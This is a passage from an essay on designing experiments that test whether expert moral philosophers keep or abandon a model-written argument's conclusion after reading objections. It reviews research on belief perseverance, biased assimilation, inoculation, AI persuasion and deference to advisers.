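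Either design would need about 140 endorsers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reversals from a half to a third. If only one expert in ten endorses the conclusion, a researcher would have to recruit about 2,800 experts for the two groups. Pooling the results for several conclusions would help, though answers from the same expert are not independent. In a small trial, it may be better to remove the replies from every argument than to measure their effect.

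Resistance can also spread from one topic to another, which complicates pooling. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock describe an experiment by Parker and colleagues in which messages that made students' attitudes to unprotected sex more resistant to attack had the same effect on their attitudes to binge drinking. An expert who reads replies to objections about forgotten promises might also become more resistant to objections about forgotten debts. A trial should therefore use largely unrelated conclusions, or show each expert arguments with replies for all of the conclusions or for none.

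### Warnings and delays

Experts have to know roughly what they are agreeing to take part in, but warning them of a strong attack on their view may change their answers. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of earlier experiments on such warnings. Warned people tended to strengthen their own case and resist when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or when they went on to hear the attack. On topics that mattered less to them, they moved towards the other side before hearing its arguments.

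A philosopher who is warned about objections to the promise conclusion could thus hold it more firmly or retreat from it before reading any. The researcher can limit this by telling everyone at the start that they may read further material for or against the conclusions. The re-ask control group must receive the same notice, or the comparison between the groups would combine the effect of the warning with that of the objections.

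The researcher also has to choose how long to wait between the first endorsement and the objections. They could reasonably assign endorsers at random to read the objections immediately, after one week or after three weeks, with a re-ask control for each interval. If prior replies protect endorsers at one week but much less at three, that would fit the decline Banas and Rains found. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock also summarise a study of attitudes to alcohol in which children who met an attack immediately after inoculation resisted it better than those who met it two weeks later.

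Besides changing the strength of the inoculation, a longer delay between two opposing messages gives the later one an advantage because, as McGuire noted, it is fresher in memory. After three weeks, an endorser may remember the objections she has just read much better than the argument that convinced her, and reverse her judgment for that reason. Letting her reread the original argument alongside the objections would reduce this problem. Inoculating messages also seem to make people talk about the subject, so the researcher should ask the endorser whether she has discussed the conclusion or read about it since the first session.

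### Which objection comes first

If earlier objections can prepare endorsers for later ones, a researcher who always presents the strongest objection last may underestimate how damaging it is. Some endorsers should therefore read it first. With four objections, the researcher could assign half the endorsers to read the strongest one first and the other half to read it last, with the remaining three in random order. The objections should appear one at a time, since people who see all four on a page will choose their own order.

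After the first objection and again after the fourth, everyone would say whether they accept the conclusion. When the strongest objection comes first, the first answers show how often it changes the minds of endorsers who haven't yet practised on the others. The final answers show whether order matters once everyone has read the same material. If fewer endorsers reverse when the strongest objection comes last, the other objections may have inoculated them. If more do, it is more likely that the last thing they read had the most influence, or that the objections added up.

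Researchers need the same care if the author replies after step 4. In McGuire's experiment, answers given after an attack restored belief almost completely when they addressed the objections in the attack (12.31), but not when they addressed other objections (9.62). A trial should therefore record which objections the author's reply answers. If endorsers return to the promise conclusion after a reply that never mentions the difference between an absent thought and a weight of zero, the researcher should ask what they now think of that objection.

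## How a belief can outlast its reasons

People who accept a conclusion may keep believing it after losing their reasons for it, even if they have never practised answering objections. Psychologists have shown how this happens by giving people false evidence, telling them it was false, and measuring how much of the resulting belief remains.

### False scores and invented firefighters

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance, at random. Participants who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly than those told they did badly. In the second experiment, observers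 who overheard the whole exchange also kept their false impressions. A longer debriefing, which described how people cling to discredited impressions, mostly removed participants' false beliefs about themselves.

People may have special reasons to hold on to beliefs about their own abilities. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, therefore chose a question in which their Stanford students had little personal stake: whether risk-takers make better firefighters. The students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half.

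In the first experiment, 60 students read these cases and wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found. Two-thirds of them then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence, had given other students the opposite evidence, and did not know the true relationship. All the students then estimated how much more often successful firefighters than unsuccessful ones would choose the risky option in new dilemmas. Students who had read about a successful risk-taker gave an average of 42 percentage points if they had not been told the evidence was made up, and 32 if they had. For students who had read about a successful cautious man, the averages were −11 and −5.5. Ten other students, who had read neither version, gave an average of 19.

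In the second experiment, with another 60 students, only some wrote an explanation. The table shows their average estimates in percentage points.

| Group | Risk-taker succeeded | Cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| No explanation, then debriefing | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Each student read a randomly assigned version, so the debriefing should have closed the gap almost completely. It closed more than half the gap among students who had written nothing, but only about a sixth among those who had written an explanation. Each average comes from ten students, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the effect of explaining was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

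### Why the belief stays

Anderson and colleagues think an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who reads about the successful risk-taker might imagine a brave man running into a burning building while a timid one stands by. The debriefing discredits the two case files, but the imagined scene still makes a link between risk-taking and success seem likely. The students could just as easily have imagined a careful man weighing the danger while a reckless one put lives at risk, but few people think of a second explanation once they have one that fits.

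The explanations from the first experiment support this account. Students who gave a general reason why risk-taking should help or hurt kept more of their belief than students who only restated what was in the files. The second experiment found a weaker pattern in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

In interviews afterwards, the students described the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. But they thought it was irrelevant, because the relationship they had found seemed obviously right. One student from the risk-taking group warned the researchers that they would never convince anybody of the opposite, although the researchers had just convinced half the students of it.

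An endorser could do the same with the promise argument. While reading it, she might tell herself that being forgotten shows a person that he never mattered. Neither premise includes this claim. If an objection later defeats Premise 2, she will still have her own explanation, and the conclusion may seem as plausible to her as before.

Not everyone reacts this way. In Siebert and Siebert (2024), *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 364 of 876 people showed belief perseverance after a retraction. The share among moral philosophers could be quite different, but even a moderate share would weaken the test. Suppose the objections would persuade 20% of endorsers to drop a sound argument's conclusion and 70% to drop an unsound one's. Then 80% would keep the sound argument's conclusion and 30% would keep the unsound one's, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If 40% of endorsers would keep either conclusion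 whatever they read, and the rest behaved as before, those shares would rise to 88% and 58%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

### Judging evidence by the side it supports

People can also protect a belief by judging evidence against it more harshly than evidence for it, which psychologists call *biased assimilation*. In the best-known experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, with criticisms and replies.

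In the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) compare the original results with their own replication. In the original experiment, supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence as better conducted by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated the other study higher by 1.8. In the replication, conducted online with 118 people, the differences were 3.2 and 2.8.

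The 1979 experiment is also famous for a second finding, that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. This finding is much weaker than the first, because the researchers asked people how far their views had moved instead of comparing their views before and after, and they had no control group. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared views before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), however, conclude in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarization does occur, but infrequently.

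Guess and Coppock also randomly varied how much evidence people read for each side. People's views moved towards the evidence whether they had started as supporters or opponents. The researchers then looked for a *backfire effect*, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it, in subgroups with different politics and strengths of opinion. Across experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, they found a sign of one only among people who cared little about gun control, and it disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons.

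A researcher therefore shouldn't expect good objections to make many endorsers more confident. People can also misreport whether they changed their minds, which is another reason to repeat the original question at step 5 instead of asking endorsers whether the objections changed theirs. If endorsers rate an objection as poor, that is weak evidence that it is poor. It also doesn't show that the objection left their confidence unchanged, because someone can criticise evidence and still become less confident after reading it.

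The bias could run either way in this test. The students in the 1979 experiment had firm opinions about capital punishment, but an endorser has only just accepted the promise conclusion, and her older belief that deliberate wrongs are worse supports the objections. She may examine the objections harshly to protect her new view, or welcome them because they let her return to the old one.

### Psychologists and failed replications

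The best evidence about experts comes from psychology, where large repeat studies, or replications, have contradicted many well-known findings. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists, including graduate students. They read descriptions of up to three findings and estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. A year or more later, they read the results of a large replication and gave new estimates.

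McDiarmid compared these estimates with the results of applying Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to each psychologist's own starting beliefs. When the replication should have lowered confidence, the average estimate fell from 63% to 28%, but the theorem gave 5%. When it should have raised confidence, the average rose from 68% to 80%, but the theorem gave 97%. The psychologists thus made about 60% of the downward revision and 40% of the upward revision that the theorem implied.

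Some of the psychologists may have changed their beliefs less because they thought the replication differed importantly from the original study. McDiarmid's calculation assumes that both studies tested the same effect, so it would wrongly count this caution as an error. But the shortfall remained among psychologists who gave the replication the highest rating for quality and saw only minor differences from the original. Their average fell to 17%, but under the rule it should have fallen to 4%.

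The psychologists showed little sign of defending favourite findings. Half of them had predicted how they would respond to various possible results, and on average they changed their beliefs more than they had predicted. Among psychologists who started out equally confident, those who wanted a finding to be true ended up only slightly more confident than the others. Those who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did no better than their colleagues, while those who scored higher on intellectual humility did slightly better.

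If moral philosophers also move only part of the way, the effect on the test will depend on their initial confidence. An endorser who is 90% confident might read objections that should reduce her confidence to 40%. If she moves only 60% of the way, she will end up 60% confident. That counts as a survival with a yes-or-no question, but as a reversal with the three options and cut-offs used earlier.

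In print, experts seem to change even less. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers cited original findings after four prominent failures to replicate them. One of the findings was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily wears it out. The original experiment had 67 participants and found a very large effect. A replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found almost none. Of the citations examined, 79% were favourable before the replication and 77% were favourable afterwards. Only about a fifth of the later articles mentioned the replication.

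Many authors may not have known about the replications, so their citations are weak evidence of how they would have responded to them. Better evidence comes from the 60 articles across all four topics that cited both the original study and the replication and still favoured the original. Of these, 29 gave no argument for doing so.

### An objection is not a retraction

The cases in the firefighter experiments were invented, so they were no evidence about real firefighters. It is fairly clear that after the debriefing, the students should have gone back to whatever they would have thought without the cases. An objection to a moral argument disputes a reason rather than removing it, and the endorser may be right to think that the objection fails. A belief that survives an objection is therefore not necessarily a case of belief perseverance.

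Telling endorsers that the argument had a disreputable source would also differ from a debriefing. Suppose they learn that a model wrote the promise argument after a coin toss decided which side it should defend. An endorser who had trusted the author's judgment should now be less confident. But the premises are as plausible as before, so one who had assessed them for herself would have little reason to change her mind.

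The endorser's concession that an objection succeeds is the closest thing to a debriefing. Suppose she gave the promise conclusion a probability of 10% at step 1 and 80% after reading the argument. She then agrees that never thinking of a claim differs from giving it zero weight, and that the argument fails, but she still gives the conclusion 60%. If the argument was her only reason for raising her probability, she should now be close to 10% again, so she needs some other reason for the remaining 50 points.

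An endorser may still have a good reason for her belief after the argument for it fails. Anderson and colleagues accept that even worthless evidence can lead someone to notice a real cause or remember good evidence they had neglected. The promise argument might similarly lead an endorser to notice how much being forgotten hurts, and it hurts even if Premise 2 is false. Anderson and colleagues' point is that chance led students to opposite beliefs, which cannot both be right. They don't claim that every student who kept a belief was unreasonable.

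A researcher could borrow this design by having half the experts read the argument that forgetting can be worse, and the other half an equally polished argument that it never is. The endorsers in each group would then read an objection that defeats their argument. If the two groups hadn't disagreed at step 1 but still disagreed after conceding the objections, at least some of them would be keeping a belief they formed because of the argument they were randomly assigned.

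### When is it reasonable to discount an objection?

An endorser might think that she doesn't need to take the objections seriously because she already knows the conclusion is true. Saul Kripke turned this thought into a puzzle, which Gilbert Harman published with a proposed solution in *Thought* (1973). For the promise conclusion, the reasoning would be:

1. I know that forgetting a promise can be worse than deliberately breaking it.
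2. Any evidence against something true is misleading.
3. So any evidence I meet against this conclusion will be misleading.
4. I should ignore evidence that I know to be misleading.
5. So I should ignore every objection to this conclusion.

Each step looks reasonable, but together they would let anyone who knows something ignore all future criticism of it. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge, even if the evidence is misleading. Once the endorser has read a strong objection, she may no longer know the conclusion, in which case she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the objection.

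This seems right but incomplete. While the endorser still knows the conclusion, she could decide never to read any objections, and then nothing would destroy her knowledge. A trial partly solves this problem by showing her the objections, although she can still skim them.

Few endorsers can claim to know a surprising conclusion after reading one argument for it, so a more useful question is how confident they are entitled to be. Suppose a serious objection is ten times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is false as if it is true. After encountering one, an endorser who was justifiably 95% confident should fall to about 66%, while one who was 80% confident should fall to about 29%. The first could reasonably still accept the conclusion without having an answer to the objection. But 95% is a lot of confidence to place in a new philosophical argument, particularly for someone who believed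 the opposite just before reading it.

Thomas Kelly defends a different kind of resistance in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He considers people who study unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, as the students in the capital punishment experiment may have done. Close study can reveal real flaws or other explanations of the results, and someone who finds them should give the evidence less weight. Two people who read the same studies may therefore end up with different total evidence, because each has found different problems. Scientists also spend more time on results that conflict with a well-supported theory than on results that fit it, which is often sensible.

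This is a good defence of an endorser who finds a real mistake in an objection, but it doesn't show that her overall view is well supported. She might have found a mistake in the original argument if she had looked as hard. Suppose the argument and the objection each contain one flaw, and a careful reading finds a flaw 80% of the time but a quick reading only 20% of the time. If she reads the argument quickly and the objection carefully, she will find only the objection's flaw 64% of the time and only the argument's flaw 4% of the time. Any flaw she finds is real, but her way of searching makes her much more likely to find a reason to keep the conclusion than a reason to doubt it. Once she knows this, she should either examine the argument just as carefully or be less confident in her verdict.

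A researcher can make the search more even by asking endorsers to identify the weakest step in both the argument and the strongest objection, and to spend a similar amount of time on each. The researcher can also ask experts at step 1 about general claims that the objections will later use, mixed in with unrelated claims. An expert might agree at the start that overlooking something differs from judging it unimportant, and then deny this when it threatens the conclusion about promises. She may have a good reason, but she should be able to say what it is. Only some experts should get these questions, because answering them could affect how they read the argument.

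### Getting reasons without hardening the view

A researcher needs to know why people accept the conclusion, but asking them to explain may strengthen their belief. In the second firefighter experiment, the gap that remained after the debriefing was almost twice as large among students who had written an explanation as among those who had not. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* confirmed an earlier finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. Asking people to explain how a policy works made them more aware of their ignorance but didn't make their positions less extreme.

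The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom about six political issues. Half wrote down their reasons before giving their opinions. On average, this didn't make their opinions more stable over time or more polarized. Many respondents had probably heard about these issues for years, whereas the firefighter students were explaining something they had just learned. An endorser is more like the students, so it is safer to ask only for her verdict and confidence at step 3 and to ask for written reasons only after the second endorsement.

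By then, however, she may misremember what first convinced her. A researcher with enough endorsers could ask a randomly chosen half for written reasons at step 3 as well. If that half has a higher survival rate, writing the reasons down probably hardened their views. A smaller trial could instead ask endorsers to mark the premise they found most convincing, which involves much less explaining.

Some instructions may make endorsers fairer to the objections. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment mixed evidence like that in the 1979 experiment. Telling people to be objective and unbiased made little difference, but the bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had supported the other side. An endorser might dismiss the objection about Ruth's neighbour because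 intuitions about single cases are unreliable. With this instruction, she would also have to ask whether she would say the same about an intuition that favoured the promise conclusion.

People can benefit from reading an opposing case that someone else has written. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared three remedies for beliefs that had outlasted a retraction. One group wrote reasons why the opposite might be true, another read such reasons, and a third learned about the bias itself. *Correction of misinformation* (2021), an earlier manuscript of the study, reports that all three helped and that reading the reasons worked considerably better than the other two. Step 4 already gives endorsers the opposing case to read, so a researcher may only need to add a short "consider the opposite" instruction.

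As with warnings, the re-ask control group should get the same instruction, and its wording should be neutral about the verdict. The researcher could encourage fairness by asking, "Would you have accepted this objection if it had supported your view?" If the instruction is "Try to see why you were wrong," the endorser can tell which answer the researcher wants.

Private answers also make it easier for endorsers to change their minds, because a philosopher who has just defended the promise conclusion in front of colleagues may not want to abandon it twenty minutes later. Code numbers let the researcher match each philosopher's first and second answers without attaching a name to either. But privacy won't remove perseverance, since the firefighter students' beliefs persisted even though they gave their final estimates anonymously.

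### Which premise is left?

After recording the second endorsement, the researcher should ask each participant who still accepts the conclusion whether she still accepts each premise, whether she thinks the premises support the conclusion, and what reasons she now has for accepting it. If these questions came first, a participant who found she had no answer to the last one might change her mind, and the researcher would then be measuring the effect of that question as well as the effect of the objections.

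Hardwicke and colleagues separated authors who defended a contradicted finding from those who kept citing it without a defence. A similar distinction works for people who still accept a moral conclusion after seeing the strongest objections, with a third category for those whose reasons have changed. The table gives an invented answer of each kind.

| Survivor's answer | What she relies on |
|---|---|
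| "Premise 2 is true, because 'weight' only means influence on Ruth's thinking." | The original argument |
| "Premise 2 is false, but being forgotten tells the neighbour that he never mattered." | A new argument |
| "Premise 2 is false, but I still think forgetting can be worse." | Nothing she can state |

The first survivor has at least answered the objection, but raters still need to judge whether her reply works, since defining weight as influence led to the absurd verdict about the falling branch. Of the 58 counterarguments Hardwicke and colleagues found, 45 appealed to differences in method or other factors that might explain why the effect had not appeared. Such factors can be real, but having a reply is not enough, because a determined defender can nearly always suggest one.

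A person who still accepts the conclusion after reading the objections may now defend it with a different argument. The new argument may be better, or it may be an explanation she made up while reading the original one. Either way, the objections she read were aimed at the original argument, so her continued belief is no evidence for that argument and very little for the new one. The researcher should count her separately from people who still rely on the original argument, and could show her objections to the new one in a later round.

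The third answer is the warning sign, because this survivor has given up her only argument for the conclusion but still accepts it. If she rejected the conclusion at step 1 and now says that it just seems true, her intuition probably came from the argument she has since abandoned. Many philosophers treat such intuitions as evidence, but hers can't replace the support that the argument failed to give. If 7 of 20 survivors answer like this, the researcher should report them alongside the survival rate, because their continued acceptance is better evidence about how beliefs persist than about whether forgetting a promise can be worse than breaking it.

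## Why endorsers change their minds

An endorser may drop a conclusion after reading objections without having found anything wrong with the argument. Suppose four philosophers accept that forgetting a promise can wrong someone more than deliberately breaking it, and all four change their minds after reading the same objections. The table gives an invented explanation from each.

| Cause of the reversal | What the endorser might write |
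|---|---|
| She saw a flaw | "Premise 2 treats a thought Ruth never had as a judgment that the claim weighs nothing." |
| The writing persuaded her | "The objections were so thorough that I couldn't go on believing it." |
| She deferred | "Whoever wrote this has obviously read more about promising than I have." |
| She returned to her earlier intuition | "Letting someone down on purpose just has to be worse." |

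A researcher who records only the second endorsement will count four reversals, though only the philosopher who saw a flaw has given a clear reason to think the argument is bad. In real cases, several causes can act on the same person, and she may not know which changed her mind.

### A third of participants switched sides

The trolley experiment in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* shows how common reversals can be. Researchers at Kobe University asked 130 people (56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83) about a switch case and a footbridge case, which closely resemble Schwitzgebel and Cushman's Switch and Push. The experimenter then reminded participants of their verdict on each case and played a recording of an opposing text appearing in the ChatGPT window. Each text contained arguments from five angles.

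In the switch case, 32.31% of participants changed sides, and in the footbridge case 36.92% did. The researchers had expected fewer people to change sides in the footbridge case, where verdicts seem to rest on a strong emotional reaction. Slightly more did, but the difference could be due to chance. Older participants changed sides somewhat more often in both cases, which could also be due to chance.

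Participants had rated the confidence and difficulty of each first verdict on five-point scales. In the switch case, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of a reversal by about 43%. The footbridge case showed a weaker pattern in the same direction. Each extra point of difficulty raised the odds by a little over 40% in both cases. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who would reverse.

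A philosopher who has just accepted a surprising conclusion probably found the question hard and is unsure of the answer, so she may be especially likely to change her mind. But unsure people also change their answers when nobody objects, as Boerstler and colleagues found in a study involving kidney patients. The Kobe experiment couldn't measure this because it had no control condition in which people were asked again without seeing objections.

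In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of verdicts changed sides without any counterargument. The Kobe study measured change differently, so subtracting that 14% from its results gives only a rough estimate of the counterarguments' effect, about 18 to 23 points. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants answered about a week apart, on a scale with a neutral midpoint. The Kobe participants answered twice in one session, which made it easier to remember and repeat their first answer. Their scale had no midpoint, so a wavering person could change sides by moving a single step.

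The experiment also included no moral experts and no human-written counterarguments for comparison. The researchers did not publish their planned analysis before collecting data (preregister it), and they describe their tests as exploratory. Participants learned only at the end that the researchers had prepared texts for both sides and that the AI had not found anyone's answer wrong. Until then, some may have taken the counterargument as a correction. The researchers say they can't tell whether people were sensibly updating their beliefs, conforming or giving in to undue persuasion.

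### Persuasion by volume

A well-written case can change minds whether or not it is right, and models now do this better than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people changed strangers' views on British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

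The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the advantage over debaters disappeared, though the debaters had also received extra coaching by then. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate.

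Objections to a moral argument contain fewer factual claims than arguments about government policy, and philosophers are used to telling one strong point from a long list of weak ones. The effect may therefore be smaller in this test, but nobody has measured it. A simple precaution is to limit the combined length of the objections to about that of the original argument.

The researcher should also present the objections as plain text instead of a conversation. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

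### Deferring to an adviser one doesn't trust

Deference may explain some reversals in the Kobe experiment, even though reversal wasn't linked to trust in AI. Three studies by Landes and colleagues suggest that people can defer to an adviser they don't especially trust. The first found models as persuasive as human advisers whom participants trusted more.

In the second study, 490 people talked to a model called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version far lower, but when it later gave sensible-looking advice on a moral dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people who had used the useful version.

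The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. Some participants read plausible reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Others read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the situation. A third group read absurd reasons, including that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

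The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and adding plausible reasons made no detectable difference. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious faults and then defer to it if it "seems good enough".

The plausible reasons were not very good, however. One was that the uncle would probably see the sale as a smart financial move. Better reasons might have persuaded more people than the recommendation alone did. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some participants may have changed their answers even without it. Moral philosophers would probably check the reasoning more closely than these participants did, but a tired philosopher reading her fifth objection might also accept an argument that merely seems good enough.

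Asking people what persuaded them doesn't settle why they changed their minds. Participants who read the plausible reasons were more likely to say that these had made them rethink, even though their answers changed no more. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, people whom a chatbot had talked out of conspiracy theories overwhelmingly credited its rational, evidence-focused approach. They may have been right, but people who had simply deferred to the chatbot would probably say the same.

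A researcher can measure deference directly by copying the third study. A random group of endorsers would be told, truthfully, that a reviewer rejects the conclusion, and would then read a neutral summary of the original argument instead of the objections. Suppose 15% of the re-ask control group reverse, compared with 30% of those told only the verdict and 35% of those who read the objections. The verdict alone would then produce 15 of the 20 percentage points that the objections seemed to add, so the researcher should not credit most of that increase to the objections' reasoning.

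### Falling back on common sense

An objection can also give an endorser a chance to return to her older belief that deliberately breaking a promise is worse.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave a famous defence of this kind of return. David Hume's principles seemed to imply that nobody could know that an ordinary object such as a pencil exists. Moore replied that he did know that his pencil existed, so at least one of the principles must be false. An endorser can turn the promise argument around in the same way:

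1. If both premises are true and they support the conclusion, forgetting a promise can be worse than breaking it.
2. Forgetting a promise can't be worse than breaking it.
3. So at least one premise is false, or the premises don't support the conclusion.

This reasoning is valid, so the choice depends on whether she is more confident in the premises or in her original view. Suppose she gives Premise 1 a probability of 90% and Premise 2 a probability of 80%, and treats them as independent, so that the probability of both being true is 72%. If they entail the conclusion, she can't consistently give it a probability below 72%. If it still seems only 20% likely to her, she has to revise at least one of these probabilities, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

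Moore's reply is very convincing about pencils but less so in ethics, where common sense has been badly wrong. People who found it obvious that slavery was acceptable could have dismissed every argument against it in this way. But a philosopher who gave her intuitions no weight would have to accept any clever argument whose flaw she couldn't find. It seems best to treat an intuition as evidence, which a good enough argument can outweigh.

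If intuitions count as evidence, the objector has an advantage whenever the conclusion is surprising. Suppose an expert gives the promise conclusion a probability of 10% before reading anything. An argument that multiplies her odds by 20 raises that to 69%, so she accepts the conclusion. An objection that divides her odds by 4 lowers it to 36%, so she now rejects the conclusion. Another expert starts at 50% on a less surprising conclusion. An equally strong argument raises her probability to 95%, and an equally strong objection lowers it only to 83%, so she still accepts the conclusion.

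The two experts get different results because they had different starting points, and neither has made a mistake. A researcher therefore can't treat a difference in reversal rates between surprising and familiar conclusions as a measure of argument quality alone. For the same reason, arguments with planted flaws should have conclusions about as surprising as those being tested.

The first expert would be wrong to count her intuition twice. Her 10% already reflected her feeling that deliberate wrongs are worse, so an objection that only reminds her of this feeling gives her no new reason to lower her confidence. The objection about the neighbour who learns that Ruth remembered is better because it describes a new case, though it draws on a similar intuition. The researcher also learns little from an endorser who simply goes back to her first view, since step 1 already recorded that she found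 the conclusion implausible.

### Objections she can't answer yet

Some endorsers will change their minds because they can't think of a reply to an objection. A good reply may still exist, and twenty minutes is not long to look for one.

Suppose every serious objection to a sound argument has a good reply, while only 40% of serious objections to unsound arguments do. Suppose an endorser finds half of these good replies in twenty minutes. She will fail to answer 50% of the objections to sound arguments and 80% of the objections to unsound ones. If she was 70% confident that the promise argument was sound, failing to answer one objection should lower her confidence to 59%.

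With another month of honest effort, she might find 90% of the replies that exist. If she still has no answer after that, her confidence should be about 27%. Failing to find a reply can therefore be much stronger evidence against the argument after a month than on the day of the trial. At 59% confidence, she may be right to suspend judgment for now, but the researcher shouldn't conclude that the objection has defeated the argument.

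### Have the model argue both ways

A researcher can estimate how much of the effect comes from skilful writing by having the same model argue both for and against the conclusion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used this method with conspiracy theories. In one experiment, 814 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these changes could be due to chance. Although an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, people rated the model's arguments for a theory as better than its arguments against one.

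When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points while the decrease stayed at 11.0. A researcher should give the objecting model the same instruction, but it will probably help less in ethics, because a model could defend either side of the promise conclusion without making a false statement of fact.

Endorsers are the wrong participants for this check, because a case for the conclusion can't much change the view of someone who already accepts it. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing people who were unsure. A trial can do the same by using the experts who suspended judgment at step 3, who would otherwise take no further part. Half of them would read the model's case for the conclusion, and half would read its case against. The model would write both cases with the same instructions and word limit.

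Suppose these experts start out 50% confident in the conclusion on average. If the case for it raises that to 62% and the case against lowers it to 38%, the model can move experts 12 points in either direction, and a reversal among endorsers is weak evidence about which side is right. If the figures are instead 53% and 32%, the case against has an advantage that the model's general skill at persuasion doesn't explain.

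That advantage might still come from common sense, so the researcher should repeat the check using arguments with planted flaws for equally surprising conclusions. If the case against the promise conclusion has a much smaller advantage than the cases against the flawed arguments' conclusions, that is some evidence that the promise argument is better than the flawed ones. If the cases for and against a conclusion persuade people equally, that doesn't show that they are equally good. In the conspiracy experiment, the model was about as persuasive when it defended the theories as when it argued against them, though nearly all of them were false.

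The size of each change may also be informative. In a version of the experiment with the model's safeguards removed, average movement was again similar in both directions, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If moral arguments behave similarly, a few experts whose confidence falls sharply may be better evidence of a real flaw than many who become slightly less sure.

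### Ask which premise failed

Asking an endorser to restate the strongest objection is also a useful check after she changes her mind. She should then name the premise or step she now rejects, so that raters can judge whether the objection applies to it. "Premise 2 fails, because never thinking of a claim isn't the same as giving it no weight" would pass, but "The whole approach seems too simple" would fail because it doesn't identify a premise or step.

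Passing shows that an endorser understood the objection, but not that the objection changed her mind. A stronger check is to change the example so that the objection no longer applies. Suppose Ruth considers setting a reminder about the hospital appointment, decides that her neighbour's lift isn't worth the bother, and then forgets it. In this version, she has judged her neighbour's claim to be light. An endorser who reversed because the original Ruth made no such judgment should find this version of the argument more convincing. If she doesn't, she probably has some other reason for rejecting the conclusion.

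Showing her the best reply to the objection works in a similar way. A defender might say that people tend to remember what they care about, so forgetting the appointment shows how little it mattered to Ruth. This also explains why the falling branch is different, since being knocked unconscious shows nothing about what Ruth cares about. An endorser who reversed because she could see no answer to the objection might now return to the conclusion, but one who fell back on common sense has less reason to, because the reply doesn't address her intuition.

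The objector could respond to this reply by pointing out that exhausted parents forget things that matter enormously to them. The endorser's reasons at this stage will probably be more informative than her final answer.

### Ask again weeks later

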